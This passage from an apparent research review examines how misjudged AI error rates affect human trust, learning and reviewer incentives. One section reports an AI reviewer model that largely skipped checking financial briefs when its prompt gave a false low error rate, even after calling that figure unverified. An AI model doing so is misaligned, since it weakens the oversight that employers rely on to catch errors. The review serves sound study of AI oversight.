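The doctor can also come to trust software that is worse than she is. Suppose the better version catches 95% of cancers and clears 80% of healthy patients, while the worse one catches 60% and clears 75%. The doctor's own accuracy, the base rate and her threshold for a biopsy are the same as before. She has the worse version but starts out 80% sure it is the better one, which is enough for her to follow it.

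Out of 1,000 patients, the software flags 120 who have cancer and 200 who don't. Each correct alarm multiplies the user's odds that she has the better version by 1.58, and each false alarm multiplies them by only 0.8, because even the better version raises many false alarms. Her trust would fall if she saw more than two false alarms for each correct one, but she sees about 1.7. Her trust therefore tends to grow while the software misses 80 of the 200 cancers, none of which she sees. If she becomes certain that she has the better version, she believes it misses 5% of cancers when it actually misses 40%, a belief gap of 35 points.

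With more luck, she could see an early run of false alarms that pushes her back to her own judgement. She would then order biopsies for some patients whose cancer the software had missed. Each missed cancer that a biopsy reveals divides the odds in the software's favour by eight, so she would probably soon reject it for good. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that both outcomes have a positive probability when the condition is common enough, which in this example means a base rate above about 17%. Below that, she always finds out that the software is worse.

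They compare the supervising doctor with two simpler ones. A doctor who always relies on her own judgement, and only notes what the software would have advised, eventually learns which version of the software she has. She sees results only for the patients she chose, but she chose without the software's help, so they include some that it would have cleared. A doctor who always follows the software's advice sees results only for the patients it flags. If the condition is rare, she can become certain that good software is bad, and if the condition is common, that bad software is good.

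### What the result depends on

The supervising doctor's one mistake is to ignore the evidence from patients who had no biopsy. In the first example, the better version flags 260 patients in 1,000 and the worse one flags 380, so she could tell them apart just by counting alarms if she knew how common cancer was among her patients. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor who makes full use of this evidence always learns the truth, as does one who sees the correct answer for every patient.

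By their formula, the doctor in the first example escapes the cycle if she gives unverified cases more than about 32% of the weight they deserve. That makes the result look fragile, but the model also makes her task unusually easy, because she knows that there are only two possible versions of the tool and exactly how accurate each would be. A real doctor rarely knows either, and she can learn little from the number of alarms if she is also unsure of the base rate.

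Overreacting to the software's mistakes can help or hurt her. In the second example, she will always end up rejecting the bad software if she counts each mistake as about 1.24 times as damaging as it really is. In the first example, she will permanently reject the good software if she counts each mistake as slightly more than twice as damaging as it really is.

The assumption that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the software's is harder to defend. If both tend to miss the same faint tumours, the biopsies she orders will reveal few of the software's misses, and she may overestimate its accuracy even if she ignores its advice.

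Hospital records could test the model's prediction that, where only one of the two choices leads to a result, experienced doctors will keep overruling good software instead of gradually learning to accept it. Continued overruling would be weak evidence on its own, since a doctor may know something about the patient that the software doesn't. A better test would compare doctors who use the software with doctors at the same hospital who record their decisions before seeing its advice. The second group should end up with more accurate beliefs about the software. Their advantage should shrink if the hospital also follows up patients who had no biopsy, for example through random audits.

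### Choosing only what looks best today

The doctor also chooses whatever seems best for the current patient and never orders a biopsy just to learn about the software. Economists call this *myopic* choice. It is reasonable when an experiment would harm someone, but it can prevent learning even in a person who considers all the evidence they have.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove this in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*. Their decision maker might be an advertiser who doesn't know how much she would sell without advertising or how much each unit of advertising adds. Suppose she would sell 10 without it, each unit adds 4, and *x* units cost her *x*²/2. She does best by buying 4 units, which gives her sales of 26 and a profit of 18. But suppose she believes she would sell 14 without advertising and that each unit adds only 2. She then buys 2 units and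 expects to sell 18. She does sell 18 on average, because 10 + 4 × 2 is also 18. Nothing she sees contradicts her belief, and she makes 2 less in profit every period than she could.

Her spending varies a little as her beliefs change, which gives her some information about the truth. But as she becomes more confident, she changes her spending less, and smaller changes give her much less information. Kaji and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, the chance that she ever fully learns the truth is zero. The main condition is that her spending responds smoothly to her beliefs, including changes in belief that leave her current sales forecast the same. The result does not apply to some decision rules, such as adjusting spending to hold expected sales at a target.

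A hospital that always leaves the same share of its scans to software could have a similar problem. If it tracks only its total number of errors, many different combinations of error rates for the doctors and the software could produce the same total. The hospital would have to vary the share, or record whether a doctor or the software made each error, to work out the two rates.

Looking ahead helps, but it doesn't guarantee learning either. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) studies a decision maker who considers what she could learn from each choice and who faces a bad outcome whose true probability is low. She either experiments forever and learns that probability, or stops and is left with an estimate at least as high as the truth. Similarly, someone who gives up on an AI tool after a few early failures can be left overestimating its error rate. Her belief gap is then negative, and she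 will never collect the evidence that would correct it.

### Tools that are good at some tasks and bad at others

So far, we have assumed that the software is equally accurate for all patients. Gans (2026) drops this assumption in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, where an AI system can answer one question well and fail on another that looks much the same. Users know the system's average accuracy but not its accuracy on the task in front of them.

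Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the right answer at certain points and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answers wander randomly between those points, so the estimate is less reliable further from them. If two known points are a distance *X* apart, and a task lies at a distance *d* from the left one, the expected squared error is

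*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

This is zero at either end of the gap and peaks at *X*/4 in the middle. The average over the gap is *X*/6, so a gap four times as long has four times the average error. The formula measures how far off the answers are, whereas an error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, so the two are only loosely comparable.

Gans compares the system to a bridge in which the known points are pylons and the long spans sag. Suppose one span is 2 metres long and the next is 8 metres. An engineer who averages the two gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average length of the span she is on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this difference the *inspection paradox*. Dividing these averages by 6 gives an average error of 0.83 for the engineer and 1.13 for the walker.

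The difference is larger if the known points lie at random along the line. With an average of λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ and the average squared gap is 2/λ². The chance that a task falls in a gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the average gap around a task is the average squared gap divided by the average gap, or 2/λ. The average error that users experience is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) that comes from giving every gap equal weight.

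The factor of two depends on how uneven the gaps are. In general, the factor is 1 plus the square of the ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their mean. It is 1 if all gaps are the same length and 1.36 for the bridge. It has no upper limit.

### Adopting a tool blindly

In Gans's model, a task is worth 1 to the user if the system makes no error on it, and its value falls steadily as the error grows, reaching zero when the error equals *q*, the most she can tolerate. If she can't tell good tasks from bad ones, she should adopt the system only if *q* is at least as large as the average error she will experience, which is 1/(3λ) for randomly placed points.

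Suppose *q* is 1 on the bridge. An employer who tests one task type per span, and weights the spans equally, measures an average error of 0.83 and buys the system. The test is accurate, but so are the complaints of the employer's workers, who experience an average error of 1.13 and would be better off without the system.

The system is still useful to someone who knows where it works:

| How she uses the system | Share of tasks | Average value per task |
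|---|---|---|
| For everything | 100% | −0.13 |
| For nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Only on the short span | 20% | 0.13 |
| Wherever the error is below 1 | 43% | 0.24 |

The last row includes both ends of the long span, where tasks are close enough to a known point to be safe. With randomly placed points, knowing which tasks are safe is most valuable when the system is on the borderline of being worth adopting. A user without this knowledge then gains nothing from the system on average, while a user with it gains about a third of what a perfect system would be worth.

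All of this assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line, wherever the known points are. That may be wrong for commercial tools, because vendors have good reason to train them on the tasks that customers bring most often. If 80% of the traffic on the bridge crossed the short span, the average span that walkers crossed would be 3.2 metres, and the engineer's figure of 5 metres would be too pessimistic. The size and even the direction of the gap between tests and use therefore depend on which tasks people bring. A test that samples from those tasks avoids this problem.

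### Learning where a tool works

A user who sees how each task turns out will soon notice that the average error is larger than it was in the test. It takes her much longer to learn which tasks cause the extra error, because she learns only about similar tasks from each result. Gans derives a limit on how uncertain she can still be about the type of task she knows least about, assuming she always tests that type next.

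The assumption that tasks lie on a line matters here, because real tasks differ in many ways at once, such as subject, length, format and wording. Under one of Gans's standard assumptions about how smoothly reliability varies (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 1), cutting the limit to a tenth takes roughly 32 times as many checks if tasks differ in only one way, and about a million times as many if they differ in ten. A user can therefore learn the weak points of a tool that fills in one standard form, but probably not those of a general assistant. The inspection paradox also holds when tasks differ in several ways, since they still fall disproportionately into large, sparsely covered regions, although the exact factor of two may not hold.

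Few users would follow such a testing plan anyway, since it means deliberately using the tool where it may fail. Gans also considers a cautious user who applies the tool only to tasks she is already confident are safe. She stops collecting evidence about other tasks, so her opinion of them never changes.

### When the tool changes

In De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the software never changes, which gives the doctor the best possible chance to learn. When vendors update real tools, her past results describe a version she no longer uses. Gans examines what happens when a user applies her beliefs about an old version to a better one.

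Suppose she has learned to avoid the middle of the 8-metre span, and an update adds a pylon there. This creates two 4-metre spans, where the error never exceeds 1, so the whole bridge is now worth using. But she still avoids the middle, so she gets no evidence that it has improved. Gans proves that if she learns only from tasks she delegates, improvements too far from her past experience are worth nothing to her until she happens to try something new. She does benefit from improvements close to the tasks she already delegates, because good results there make her more confident about similar tasks.

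Gans assumes that an update never makes the system worse at anything, so in his model a user's old experience can only make her too cautious. If an update did make a tool worse at some tasks, she would keep trusting it with them. She would discover the decline sooner than she would discover an improvement at tasks she avoids, because she would still be using the tool, but only if she could see the results.

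Researchers could test these predictions with usage logs. After an update that improves a tool on every type of task, experienced users should be slower than new ones to try it on tasks where the old version was weak. A general improvement that doubles the number of known points should halve the errors in tests and in use, but leave the ratio between them unchanged. To measure that ratio, an employer would need the error rate for each type of task and the number of times its workers use the tool for each type.

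## Models of checking: how a wrong error rate changes human oversight

An employer that has measured its tool's error rate still needs someone to check the tool's work, and it usually can't see how carefully that person checks. In principal-agent terms, the reviewer's care is a hidden action. How carefully he checks depends on the error rate he assumes, because that determines how many errors he expects to find.

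### The price of a careful check

Suppose that checking one result costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and that his employer pays him a bonus for each error he catches. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 checks cost him $1,000 and catch 80 errors, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to cover his effort. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, the same 1,000 checks catch only 8 errors, so the bonus must be at least $125.

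The reviewer uses the error rate he presumes to decide whether the bonus justifies the effort of checking. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the employer offers $12.50 per error caught, but he has read in a brochure that the rate is 1%. He expects to earn 10 cents for each dollar of effort, so he approves everything unread, and 10% of the final results are wrong instead of 2%. The employer could get him to check by offering $125, but he would then catch ten times as many errors as he expected, and the employer would pay $10 per result instead of $1.

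The opposite mistake, overestimating the error rate, tends to correct itself, because checking gives the reviewer evidence that he wouldn't get if he never checked. A reviewer who assumes a 10% error rate when the true rate is 1% will start checking for $12.50, catch about 8 errors in his first 1,000 results instead of the 80 he expected, and realise that the work doesn't pay.

Paying a reviewer for every correct result, including those the tool got right by itself, is much more expensive than paying him only for the errors he catches. At a 10% error rate, checking raises the share of correct results from 90% to 98%. To repay a dollar's worth of effort per result, he must receive $12.50 for each correct one, which averages $12.25 across all results. At a 1% error rate, checking raises the share only from 99% to 99.8%, so his average pay must rise to about $125 for the same effort, nearly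 all of it for answers the tool got right without him.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the *human–AI contracting paradox*. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, derive it as a special case of a broader result. In their model, the tool is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes an effort *e* corrects a wrong result with probability *q*(*e*). The final result is then right with probability

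1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

The employer can base the reviewer's pay only on which final results were right, and can't fine him. As *p* shrinks, a careful reviewer's record becomes almost identical to a careless one's. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the average pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. Other schemes, such as a bonus for a flawless batch, may cost less. But even for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the minimum average pay still grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*.

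This proof doesn't cover the bonus for caught errors, which depends on whether the tool was wrong as well as on whether the final result was right. On average, that bonus costs the employer only $1 per result at either error rate. But the employer has to confirm each catch, and a reviewer who dislikes risk will want extra pay if his income depends on eight $125 bonuses in 1,000 checks. Checking also isn't worth paying for if an uncaught error costs the employer less than $125. Part of the "paradox" is therefore an ordinary result of having a better tool, and the rest comes from paying reviewers for results the tool had already got right.

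According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, a rational employer facing Bastani and Cachon's problem might limit or delay its use of advanced tools, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar problem in investment projects, where better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks. There is some evidence that real people slacken. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions.

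### Planted errors and predictable ones

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately show the reviewer wrong AI answers on a small, random share of tasks for which it already knows the right answer, and pay him a bonus for each of these planted errors he corrects. If it plants errors in 5% of tasks in our example, a $25 bonus is enough, because 5% × 80% × $25 is $1. The average cost is also $1 per task, however rarely the tool makes mistakes of its own.

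Their model assumes that the reviewer knows the tool's true error rate, but the equation for his effort does not include that rate. The scheme should therefore also work on a reviewer who has been given the wrong rate, provided he knows how often the employer plants errors. It fails if he can spot planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the tool's own past mistakes, which look natural because the tool really made them. A hospital would also need to use old scans, since a false finding planted on a current patient's scan could harm the patient if the doctor didn't catch it.

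The method, combined with a better choice of which cases to label, cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 80% in tests on survey data and 70% in tests on protein data. The reviewers in those tests were simulated and behaved exactly as assumed in the model, so the savings for a real employer are still unknown.

Checking also costs less when errors are predictable. Suppose the tool's overall error rate is 1%, but all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of cases, where its error rate is 10%. The reviewer can then check 100 results in 1,000 instead of all of them, and the bonus per caught error falls from $125 to $12.50. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to trust the AI as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its work.

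### When a better tool lowers output

A reviewer who skips checks may use the time to finish more work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with *C* hours to divide among projects. Each project takes a fixed time *t*₀ to set up, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends a time *t* reviewing the result. The AI fails with probability *f*, and his review misses a share e⁻ᵗ of its failures. The expected number of successful projects is

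(1 − *f*e⁻ᵗ) × *C*/(*t* + *t*₀).

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the review time *t* that maximises the number of successful projects, based on what he believes the AI's error rate *f* to be. In the model, *f* falls exponentially as the AI becomes larger, and the worker can misjudge how fast it falls. Suppose the true error rate is 10%. If he thinks the rate falls twice as fast as it does, he presumes the square of the true rate, which is 1%. If he thinks it falls half as fast, he presumes the square root, which is about 32%.

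The table uses invented numbers to show how many projects succeed in 10,000 minutes, about a month's work. Setting up a project takes 90 minutes, and ten minutes of review leaves 37% of the AI's failures uncorrected. The error rate each worker assumes is in brackets.

| AI's true error rate | Accurate belief | AI overestimated | AI underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 85 | 82 (25%) | 84 (71%) |
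| 32% | 89 | 76 (10%) | 87 (56%) |
| 20% | 93 | 89 (4%) | 90 (45%) |
| 10% | 100 | 100 (1%) | 95 (32%) |

When the AI's error rate drops from 50% to 32%, the worker who overestimates the AI's accuracy completes fewer projects successfully than before, and fewer than he would without AI. At 50%, he reviews each project for ten minutes. At 32%, he thinks the rate is 10%, which would be too low to justify review, so he stops reviewing. He attempts 111 projects instead of 100, but almost a third of them fail. Once the true rate falls to 10%, skipping review is the right choice and his mistaken belief does no harm.

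Qi and Wang prove that if a worker overestimates the AI badly enough, his output falls over some range of improvements to the AI. A worker who underestimates the AI spends too long on each project. Improvements still always raise his output, but more slowly.

The paradox arises only if the worker's beliefs about the AI change when the AI does. If he kept reviewing for ten minutes after the upgrade, the upgrade could only help him. New versions are therefore dangerous when they raise expectations faster than they reduce errors. The model also treats a failed project as worth nothing rather than harmful. If failures did damage, as a missed tumour would, the worker who overestimates the AI would do worse than the table shows.

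### Why a correct belief need not raise profit

Qi and Wang show that telling workers the AI's true error rate can reduce the employer's profit. The employer pays for each use of the AI and the worker doesn't, so the worker attempts more projects, and reviews each one less, than the employer would like. A worker who somewhat underestimates the AI's accuracy reviews more, which moves him closer to the level the employer prefers.

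Their formula implies that the employer does best if the worker presumes the true error rate divided by 1 − *k*, where *k* is the AI's cost per project as a share of what a success is worth. Suppose a success is worth $100 to the employer and the AI costs $20 per project. At a true error rate of 32%, the ideal presumed rate is 40%. The worker's monthly value to the employer is then:

| Error rate the worker presumes | Employer's monthly profit |
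|---|---|
| 10% | $5,375 |
| 32% (the truth) | $6,925 |
| 40% | $6,947 |
| 56% | $6,905 |

Correcting the worker who presumes 10% raises profit by $1,550 a month, while correcting the one who presumes 40% lowers it by $22. With these numbers, the employer has a strong reason to correct overestimates and only a trivial reason to leave mild underestimates alone.

The employer could instead charge workers for part of the AI's cost, which gives them a reason to review more without misleading them. Qi and Wang find that this works well when the AI is cheap. When it is expensive, a large charge makes workers stop using it, particularly those who already underestimate the AI.

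### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the later work that uncaught errors cause. In its main example, finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average and fixing it takes ten, while an uncaught error adds ten hours of work later. Checking is then worthwhile if the error rate is above about 0.85%.

Above that point, a reviewer who knows the true rate lets errors through in 0.85% of results, however good or bad the tool is. A better tool saves him checking time, but he doesn't produce more accurate work until the tool's error rate falls below 0.85%. If the true rate is 10% and he presumes 1%, he checks for less than a minute instead of about 12, and errors get through in 8.5% of results. He appears to have saved about 12 minutes per result, but the total cost, including the later repairs, rises by 33.5 minutes. The opposite mistake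 costs only 7 minutes. In general, if the true rate is *m* times the presumed one and he still does some checking, the loss is

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*),

where κ is the average time needed to find an error.

Lijo tested part of this theory on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures and at most one planted error. It could look up one figure at a time in the companies' filings. In its prompt, each lookup counted as a loss of 3 minutes and each uncaught error as a loss of 600. Checking all nine figures therefore meant a loss of 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

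In 120 reviews where the prompt stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything 96% of the time. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54%, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. The theory predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate. A partial check would have been slightly better near the break-even point, since a single lookup caught about a third of the errors. At a 5% error rate, one lookup beat a full check by about four minutes per brief.

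Lijo then gave the reviewer a false rate. Errors were present in 30% of the briefs, but the prompt said 3%:

| What the prompt said | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the truth) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with advice to treat the figure as unverified | 26 of 40 | 17.5% |

When given the false 3% error rate, the reviewing model spent 21 fewer minutes checking each brief, but the errors it missed led to an average loss of 135 minutes. It still corrected the error whenever it looked up a figure that revealed it, so all the harm came from checking less. Advice to distrust the reported rate barely helped. In 26 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

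The two rates lie on opposite sides of 4.5%, as the harmful figures did in the earlier example of the clerk with a 5% threshold. A false figure of 10% would probably have done no harm here, since the reviewer always checked everything at that rate. The reviewer also checked everything when the prompt gave no rate. It found nothing to correct in 20 real AI drafts, and the drafter and reviewer together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

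This is good evidence that a false error rate can make an AI reviewer stop checking when its prompt states explicit costs. It is much weaker evidence about people, who are rarely given such exact costs and may get bored or worry about blame. The experiment was small and used one reviewer model. Lijo, an independent researcher, prepared the paper with substantial help from Claude, but he has published the code and the logs of every trial.

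### Giving the AI or the human the final say

An employer can also change a person's effort by changing who decides. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a manager choosing a project. An AI identifies her best option with probability *E*. An employee can also investigate the options, but this takes effort, and he favours the project that suits him. If the AI has the final say, his work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so he is tempted to make less effort, or "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving him the final say makes him work harder, but the manager must then accept his favourite project whenever he finds it.

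Suppose the manager's best project is worth 100 to her and the employee's favourite is worth 80. With no AI, the employee always finds the options and she gets 80. Under one of the paper's simple cost functions, he finds them with probability 1 − *E* when the AI has the final say, where *E* is the AI's probability of success. An AI that succeeds 40% of the time then gives her, on average, 40 from projects it finds and about 29 from projects he finds, or 69 in total. She is better off with an AI than without one only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

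Athey and colleagues conclude that a manager may deliberately give up some of an AI's accuracy to get more effort from her employee. She may choose a less reliable AI than she could have. She may even prefer a biased one whose recommendations the employee dislikes, because he will work harder to avoid them.

The model assumes that everyone knows how reliable the AI is. If the employee believes that the AI with a 40% success rate succeeds 90% of the time, he has only a 10% chance of finding the options, and the manager's result falls from 69 to 45. She would then need to correct his belief before judging whether the AI was worth having.

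### When a more informative algorithm makes decisions worse

Even a reviewer who knows exactly how accurate an algorithm is may use it in ways his employer would not want. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies a person who has information the algorithm lacks but whose aims differ from his employer's. Her motivating example is child-protection screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment and a social worker decides whether to investigate those below certain thresholds. She assumes that the worker investigates too rarely because investigations are a burden to him.

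An example with invented numbers shows how the algorithm can make things worse. Out of 1,000 reports, 500 concern a child in danger. The agency wants an investigation if the chance of danger is above 50%, but the worker investigates only if it is 70% or more. His own reading of a report is right 80% of the time. Without the algorithm, he investigates the reports he finds worrying, since each has an 80% chance of involving danger, and he makes the right decision in 800 cases.

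He now gets an algorithm that is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to his. Among the 500 reports with low scores, 30% concern a child in danger. If one of these reports worries him, the chance of danger is 63%. That is high enough for the agency to want an investigation but too low for him to start one, so he investigates none of the 500. He still follows his own reading of the 500 reports with high scores.

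| | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 800 | 750 |
| Children in danger whom he misses | 100 | 220 |
| Needless investigations | 100 | 30 |

The agency can't fix this by ignoring him and acting on the scores alone, because it would then be right in only 700 cases. Xu proves that there are always some situations in which having no algorithm is better than having the most informative one available, unless the two parties' aims match exactly or the human's information can settle a case for certain.

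A policy of always leaving the decision to a human can also make decisions less accurate. If a stronger algorithm put the chance of danger at 85%, the agency could investigate every such report and be right 85% of the time. The worker would drop the reports that didn't worry him and be right only 80% of the time. Xu applies this result to the European Union's AI Act by treating its requirement for effective human oversight as a rule that a human must always decide. That rule is stricter than the wording she quotes.

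The worker in the example has no belief gap, and he would decide better if he had one. If he thought the algorithm was wrong 38% of the time instead of 30%, low scores would reassure him less, so he would investigate the worrying reports that had low scores and again be right in 800 cases. Xu's proposed remedy works in a similar way without deceiving him about the algorithm's accuracy. The agency would design the algorithm so that a low score left a higher chance of danger, while making high scores as informative as possible. Xu acknowledges that users who noticed this design might stop trusting the algorithm.

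## Experiments on how people respond to stated accuracy

In the models so far, people hold some belief about a tool's error rate and act on it. Experiments can test whether a published figure changes that belief, and whether the belief changes what people do. Most experimenters state a tool's accuracy instead of its error rate. A stated accuracy of 90% is equivalent to a reported error rate of 10%.

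### Stated accuracy and experience

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, were the first to vary a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy separately. The stated figure described the model's results on earlier test data, while the observed figure was how often it was right on the cases participants worked through themselves. Lay participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, and could change their answer after seeing the model's.

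The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected how much they trusted it, but the stated accuracy had a small effect. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the numbers. People who were told nothing about the model's accuracy agreed with it in about 75% of their final answers. When they disagreed with it at first, they switched to its answer 30% of the time. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% changed neither number, and stating 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%. When participants learned halfway through how the model had done on their own cases, the stated accuracy no longer had an effect.

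*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same kind of task but also showed participants the model's confidence in each prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin recruited 1,224 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant judged 40 speed-dating cases with a model whose stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%. In the first 20 cases, the model was right either 55% or 95% of the time, and participants learned its accuracy on those cases only after finishing them. The model's confidence scores were either all between 50% and 80% or all above 80%.

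Two groups of people saw identical predictions from a model that was right 55% of the time. One group read that the model was 90% accurate, and the other read that it was 60% accurate. This 30-point difference raised people's estimate of how likely the predictions were to be right by only 2.7 percentage points. The higher stated figure also made people switch to the model's answer 5.5 percentage points more often.

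In the last 20 cases, every participant saw the same predictions, and 16 of the 20 were right. The table shows how much their answers still depended on what they had read and seen earlier. Each number is the difference between two group averages, divided by the spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| What differed between groups | Belief that predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
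|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence (high or low) | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy (90% or 60%) | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10, possibly zero |
| Observed accuracy (95% or 55%) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on behaviour, although it came from only 20 cases, too few to measure accuracy reliably. A tool that is right 80% of the time will usually get between 12 and 19 of 20 cases right, an observed accuracy of 60% to 95%. People who rely on their first impressions instead of the vendor's figure may therefore replace a biased number with a very noisy one.

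The confidence scores changed people's stated beliefs but did not clearly change their behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants may have anchored on the score, because they stated their belief right after seeing it, on the same 0-to-1 scale. They also suggest that people may follow a model only once their belief passes some threshold. People could then change their belief considerably without changing their decision, like the clerk who checks invoices only above a 5% error rate. High stated accuracy made people switch more often, but only when the model had done well in the first 20 cases.

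### Explaining the figure

People might ignore a stated accuracy because they don't understand it. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 281 participants, who each accepted or rejected ten loan applications and could revise their answers after seeing an AI system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the percentage and was also told that the system was about as reliable as one of three things: five-day weather forecasts, the AstraZeneca vaccine at protecting against Covid, or French trains at running on time.

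Neither the percentage nor the comparisons changed how often people followed the advice. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 70%. Participants averaged 54% with advice alone, 55% with the percentage and 48% with a comparison. The drop to 48% was too large to put down to chance. He and colleagues suspect that the comparisons drew attention to the risk that the system was wrong, but they did not test this.

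The comparisons had mixed success as explanations. People who knew the subject of their comparison well said they understood the system better than people who didn't, and they found the comparison more useful. The comparison with French trains did worst, partly because many participants did not know how punctual the trains are. But the three groups did not differ overall in how well they said they understood the system, and the experiment did not test their actual understanding. Fourteen of the 57 people who criticised the comparisons said the percentage was already clear enough. In a follow-up, 248 participants each saw all three kinds of comparison, which again did not improve reliance.

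He and colleagues conclude that people probably overestimated their own skill at judging loans. The scores fit that explanation, but the experiment did not measure what participants thought of their own skill. A simpler possibility is that most people already presume an AI system is right about three-quarters of the time, so reading "75%" gives them no reason to behave differently. This would also fit the earlier speed-dating experiments, in which people who read a figure of 60% or 70% behaved like people who read none. Participants who were generally more willing to trust automated systems did follow the advice more often, which suggests that much of their presumed error rate came from views they already held.

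### A market with bad tools in it

In all these experiments, participants had one tool and decided how far to follow it. Buyers usually also have to choose between tools, some of which may be much worse than they look. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small version of Akerlof's market for lemons to see how people choose, in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*.

The experiment had 330 participants, who each made 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a photograph showed signs of skin cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI tools. Afterwards they saw the right answer, and ten new tools replaced the old ones. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, and a wrong one earned nothing.

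Good tools were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. One sentence of the paper reverses the second figure, but the average payoff from a bad tool confirms it, since 4.5 coins is 15% of 30. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten tools were bad. Participants knew that this proportion stayed the same throughout but weren't told what it was.

The groups also differed in what they could find out about each tool:

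- With no disclosure, participants saw only the tools' names.
- With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy label of roughly 65% or 90%. Every good tool had the high label, but so did one bad tool in three.
- With full disclosure, they also saw a rating of the data behind the tool, which exposed the remaining bad ones. Erlei and colleagues tested this only with nine bad tools.

The high label was therefore an imperfect signal, like a vendor's result on a favourable test set, but a low label always meant a bad tool.

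Suppose six of the ten tools are bad. Two of those six have the high label, and so do all four good ones, so a high label means a four-in-six, or two-in-three, chance that the tool is good. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3.

A good tool earns 27 coins per decision on average, and a bad one earns 4.5. Two-thirds of the tools with high labels are good, so choosing among them at random earns 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins. Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time by themselves, which earns 16.5 coins. Delegating to a tool with a high label therefore earns 3 coins more per decision than deciding alone. Without labels, a random tool earns 13.5 coins, so delegating earns 3 coins less than deciding alone.

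Even the better choice involves a large reporting gap. The label implies an error rate of about 10%, but a tool picked at random from those with the high label is wrong 35% of the time. The same sums for the other groups give:

| Bad tools out of ten | Chance that a random tool is good | Chance that a tool with a high label is good | Gain from delegating without labels | Gain from delegating to a high label |
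|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 3.8 coins | 7.7 coins |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | −3 coins | 3 coins |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | −9.8 coins | −6.4 coins |

Erlei and colleagues report somewhat different gains for three and nine bad tools, but the signs are the same. An average participant who wanted to earn as many coins as possible would always delegate if three tools were bad and never delegate if nine were. With six, she would delegate only if she could see the labels.

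### Better choices at the same rate

Participants responded to the number of bad tools, but much too weakly. Across the groups with and without labels, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three tools were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. People without labels learned slowly from their results, even though they saw the right answer every time. When Erlei and colleagues asked how many of the ten tools were bad, participants guessed too high when the answer was three and too low when it was six or nine. Their guesses did not clearly improve over the 30 rounds.

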